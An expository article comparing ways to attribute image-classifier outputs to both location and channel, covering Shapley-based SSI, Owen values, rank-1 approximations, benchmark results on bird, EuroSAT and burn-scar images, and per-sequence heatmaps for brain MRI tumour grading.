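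$$\Phi(g,c) = \sum_{R \not\ni c} \frac{|R|!\,(C-|R|-1)!}{C!}\,\big[z_g(R \cup \{c\}) - z_g(R)\big]$$

These scores always add up to the effect of replacing the whole cell:

$$\sum_c \Phi(g,c) = z_g(\text{all channels}) - z_g(\text{no channels})$$

To prove this, suppose we restore the channels of a colour image in the order red, green, blue. The three changes in output are $z_g(r) - z_g(\varnothing)$, $z_g(rg) - z_g(r)$ and $z_g(rgb) - z_g(rg)$. Their sum is $z_g(rgb) - z_g(\varnothing)$, because the intermediate terms cancel. Every order gives the same total, so the average over orders does too.

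With $b$ already present, $a_1$ and $a_2$ each get 1/2 in both versions of the example, and G's channel sum is 1. The table compares the approaches.

| | G's sum, all three inputs needed | G's sum, $b$ and either channel needed | Total over the image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley value, each channel a player | 2/3 | 1/3 | 1 |
| Owen value, channels grouped by pixel | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 |
| SSI | 1 | 1 | 2 |

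The last column shows the drawback. SSI also gives H a score of 1, because removing H lowers the output by 1 too, so the scores in the map add up to 2 although the output rose by only 1.

Ma and colleagues prove that no rule can avoid this for every model. Their counterexample has two pixels with one channel each, and the output is 1 only if both are present. Removing either pixel lowers the output from 1 to 0. Scores that equal these removal effects add up to 2, so they can't also add up to the total output of 1.

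SSI can also underestimate contributions. If either of two pixels is enough to produce an output of 1, removing only one of them doesn't change the output. SSI therefore gives both pixels zero, and the map is blank even though the two pixels together account for the whole output. Shapley and Owen values would give each pixel 1/2. Neighbouring pixels in real images often carry much the same information, so SSI could miss evidence that appears in several places. Large grid cells probably reduce the problem, because one cell then contains most of the copies.

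### One heatmap times one channel profile

Ma and colleagues tested SSI on CUB-200, EuroSAT and HLS Burn Scar. CUB-200 has 11,788 ordinary colour photographs of 200 bird species, and HLS Burn Scar has six-band satellite images with masks showing burned land. They divided the CUB-200 images into 16 × 16 cells and the images in the other two datasets into 8 × 8 cells. They used classifiers for CUB-200 and EuroSAT, and a network that labels each pixel as burned or not for HLS Burn Scar.

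One test asks whether a full set of channel maps is necessary at all. A simpler explanation would consist of a single heatmap $s(g)$ and a single list of channel weights $q(c)$:

$$A(g,c) = s(g)\,q(c)$$

Such a table of scores is called rank-1, and its channels have the same relative importance everywhere. Suppose a bird's blue head gets 4 from the blue channel and its red belly gets 4 from the red channel. The heatmap would be 4 at both places and the channel weights would be half red and half blue, so their product would give each colour a score of 2 at both places.

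For every method, Ma and colleagues computed the rank-1 table closest to the full set of scores and ran the deletion test on both, replacing deleted values with each channel's mean. Each cell below gives the result for the full scores, then for the rank-1 version; lower values are better. DeepSHAP and KernelSHAP are two ways of approximating Shapley values, and RISE multiplies a heatmap from random masks by one weight per channel.

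| Method | Birds | EuroSAT | Burn scars |
|---|---|---|---|
| SSI | 0.0088, 0.0104 | 0.1397, 0.1682 | 0.1545, 0.1657 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.0112, 0.0126 | 0.2097, 0.2267 | 0.2160, 0.2723 |
| DeepSHAP | 0.0112, 0.0127 | 0.2078, 0.2255 | 0.2149, 0.2704 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.0178, 0.0222 | 0.2434, 0.2824 | 0.2096, 0.2558 |
| RISE | 0.0183, 0.0183 | 0.2130, 0.1969 | 0.2888, 0.2871 |

Restricting SSI to one heatmap and one channel profile (rank 1) makes it worse by 18% on birds, 20% on EuroSAT and 7% on burn scars. Ma and colleagues conclude that this simpler form can't replace the full scores. But rank-1 SSI still beats the full scores of every other method in the table on all three datasets, so most of SSI's lead must come from something other than letting the channel profile vary by location. With a baseline of zero, rank-1 SSI did slightly better than full SSI on burn scars (0.1175 against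 0.1203), but the difference is well within the margin of error.

The deletion test also favors SSI, because it starts from the full image and replaces cells with the same baseline SSI uses. Insertion starts from an empty image, which SSI never does, so SSI's lead there is more impressive. On burn scars it scored 0.664, against 0.632 for DeepSHAP and 0.613 for RISE. On birds its lead over RISE was small, 0.713 to 0.689.

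### Finding the burned land after summing

After summing the channels, Ma and colleagues highlighted the top 10% of each image and measured its overlap with the burned area. SSI scored 0.389, DeepSHAP 0.278, RISE 0.191 and KernelSHAP 0.093. For birds, where the target was a box around the bird, SSI and DeepSHAP scored almost the same, at 0.221 and 0.215. Scores in the bird test have to be low because only 10% of each image is highlighted. If the box fills 40% of the photograph, for example, the overlap can't exceed 0.25.

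The burn-scar result is good evidence for the map of summed scores, but that map doesn't require SSI. Its value at each cell is the drop in output when the baseline replaces the cell, which is what occlusion with non-overlapping patches measures. For an 8 × 8 grid, occlusion needs 65 model runs, one for the intact image and one for each cell, while SSI needs up to 4,480. A user who wants only the pooled heatmap can therefore skip the Shapley calculation, which matters only for dividing each cell's effect among its channels. Ma and colleagues didn't include plain occlusion in their comparison.

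To check that division, they compared the highest-scoring channels with the bands specialists would expect. For burn scars, these were red and the two short-wave infrared bands. SSI's top band was one of these three in 95% of images, compared with 90% for Integrated Gradients and 50% for a random guess. SSI's top three bands included 60% of the expected ones, compared with 50% for random guessing.

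These figures may understate how well the methods did. Ma and colleagues left near-infrared off the list because burned land reflects less of it, so its brightness is negatively associated with burning. That association suggests a negative gradient, but a dark near-infrared value can still make a positive contribution, since replacing it with the brighter average would make the land look less burned. A method that correctly credited near-infrared would therefore score lower.

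### What SSI costs

For a three-channel image, SSI runs the network on all eight combinations of channels in each cell, so each bird photograph needed 256 × 8 = 2,048 runs. SSI uses a coarse grid because covering every pixel of a 224 × 224 photograph would take about 400,000 runs. For images with more channels, it samples ten random channel orders per cell instead of using every combination, and each 13-band EuroSAT image needed up to 8,960 runs. Integrated Gradients used 300 steps, although each step also requires a backward pass through the network.

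Sampling affects only how the cell's effect is divided among channels. In every order, the channels' contributions add up to the cell's full effect, so the channel sum is exact even with a single order.

The individual channel scores are less certain. For EuroSAT, Ma and colleagues calculate with 95% confidence that no score is off by more than 0.0067, which they call small compared with the differences between methods in the deletion test. But those differences are not in the same quantity as the channel scores. The widest range of any channel's effect across the sampled orders was only 0.0093, so the bound of 0.0067 allows an error of 72% of that range. Actual errors are probably much smaller because the bound assumes the worst case, but the bound is weak support for stopping at ten orders.

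SSI still took much less computation than estimating Owen values, which required up to 76,800 runs per burn-scar image. It also scored better on every measure Ma and colleagues report for both methods, though sometimes by a small margin. With the top 5% of the image highlighted, the overlap with the burned land was 0.311 for SSI and 0.299 for the Owen estimate.

Sensors with hundreds of bands would need their bands grouped first, because neighbouring bands are nearly identical. Replacing one band while keeping the rest also creates a combination of readings that no real surface would produce, so the model's response may be unreliable.

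### A separate panel for each channel

The alternative to pooling is to draw one heatmap per channel. Jin, Li and Hamarneh (2021) argued for this in *One Map Does Not Fit All*, using brain tumour scans with four MRI sequences. T1C, which radiologists take after injecting a contrast agent, shows where the tumour takes up the agent, while T2 and FLAIR show the swelling around the tumour. Plain T1 is mostly useful for anatomy. A pooled heatmap might mark the tumour correctly without showing whether the network had used the contrast uptake or the swelling.

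Which channel a heatmap highlights can matter to doctors. Jin, Li and Hamarneh (2022), in *Evaluating Explainable AI on a Multi-Modal Medical Imaging Task*, showed heatmaps to six neurosurgeons, one of whom reported spending "90% of my time" on the T1C channel. The same surgeon gave one set of heatmaps 75 out of 100 because it marked the tumour well on FLAIR but should have put more weight on T1C. The surgeon could not have made that criticism of a pooled map, because it doesn't show how much weight each channel received.

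Jin and colleagues tested which sequences the network used by treating the four sequences as players and the network's accuracy as the payoff. For one of the five trained networks in the 2021 study, the Shapley values were 0.55 for T1C, 0.16 for FLAIR, 0.03 for T1 and −0.04 for T2. They sum to 0.70, the difference between the network's accuracy with all four sequences (about 0.91) and with none (roughly 0.21). About 21% of the patients had low-grade tumours, so the network presumably classified every blank scan as low-grade.

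They then added up the positive scores in each sequence's heatmap and checked whether the totals ranked the sequences in the same order. In the 2022 study with six surgeons, gradient times input had a rank correlation of 0.87, compared with 0.47 for the plain gradient. This would be expected if gradients followed the scale of each sequence. But *Guidelines and Evaluation of Clinical Explainable AI in Medical Image Analysis* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2022) reports a smaller gap, 0.64 to 0.49. The best method there was SmoothGrad, at 0.72, and it averages plain gradients, so scale is evidently not the whole explanation.

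Some methods can't produce a separate map for each sequence. Grad-CAM works on a layer where the network has already mixed the sequences, and Kernel SHAP used one set of image segments for all of them, so both produced four copies of the same heatmap.

Even methods that produce a different map for each sequence often highlight the wrong places. Jin and colleagues made artificial scans in which only the T1C tumour reliably indicated the grade, and tests confirmed that the network relied on it. They scored each method by the share of its T1C heatmap that fell inside the tumour. Guided backpropagation scored highest, at 0.49, and most of the 16 methods scored below 0.25.

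Panels also take more work to read. The neurosurgeons saw a column for each sequence, with the scan, the heatmap and an overlay in separate rows. Each explanation therefore had 12 pictures, each a video through the slices of the brain. Users in a pilot study also found negative scores hard to interpret, which is one reason Jin and colleagues set them to zero when evaluating the heatmaps, though not when displaying them. The 30 neurosurgeons in the later study understood that the coloured areas were important to the network but were often puzzled about why. They rated different attribution methods in this layout, so we can't tell from these studies whether a single pooled heatmap would have served them better or worse.

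As with sets of images, giving each panel its own colour scale makes a weak panel look as strong as the strongest one. A shared scale prevents this when the panels show contributions. When they show gradients for channels in different units, the differences in strength between panels on a shared scale just reflect the choice of units.

Sometimes a user needs only the total for each channel. In *Relevance analysis of MRI sequences for automatic liver tumor segmentation*, Chlebus, Abolmaali and colleagues (2019) wanted to know which sequences a network could do without, because hospitals don't all record the same ones. A bar chart of the channel totals is enough to show this, without a heatmap.

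For a 13-band satellite image, a reasonable compromise would be to show one heatmap of the signed channel sum and a bar chart of each band's contribution in whatever region the viewer selects. Bands that lowered the output would have negative bars, and the 13 bars would add up to the region's total on the heatmap.
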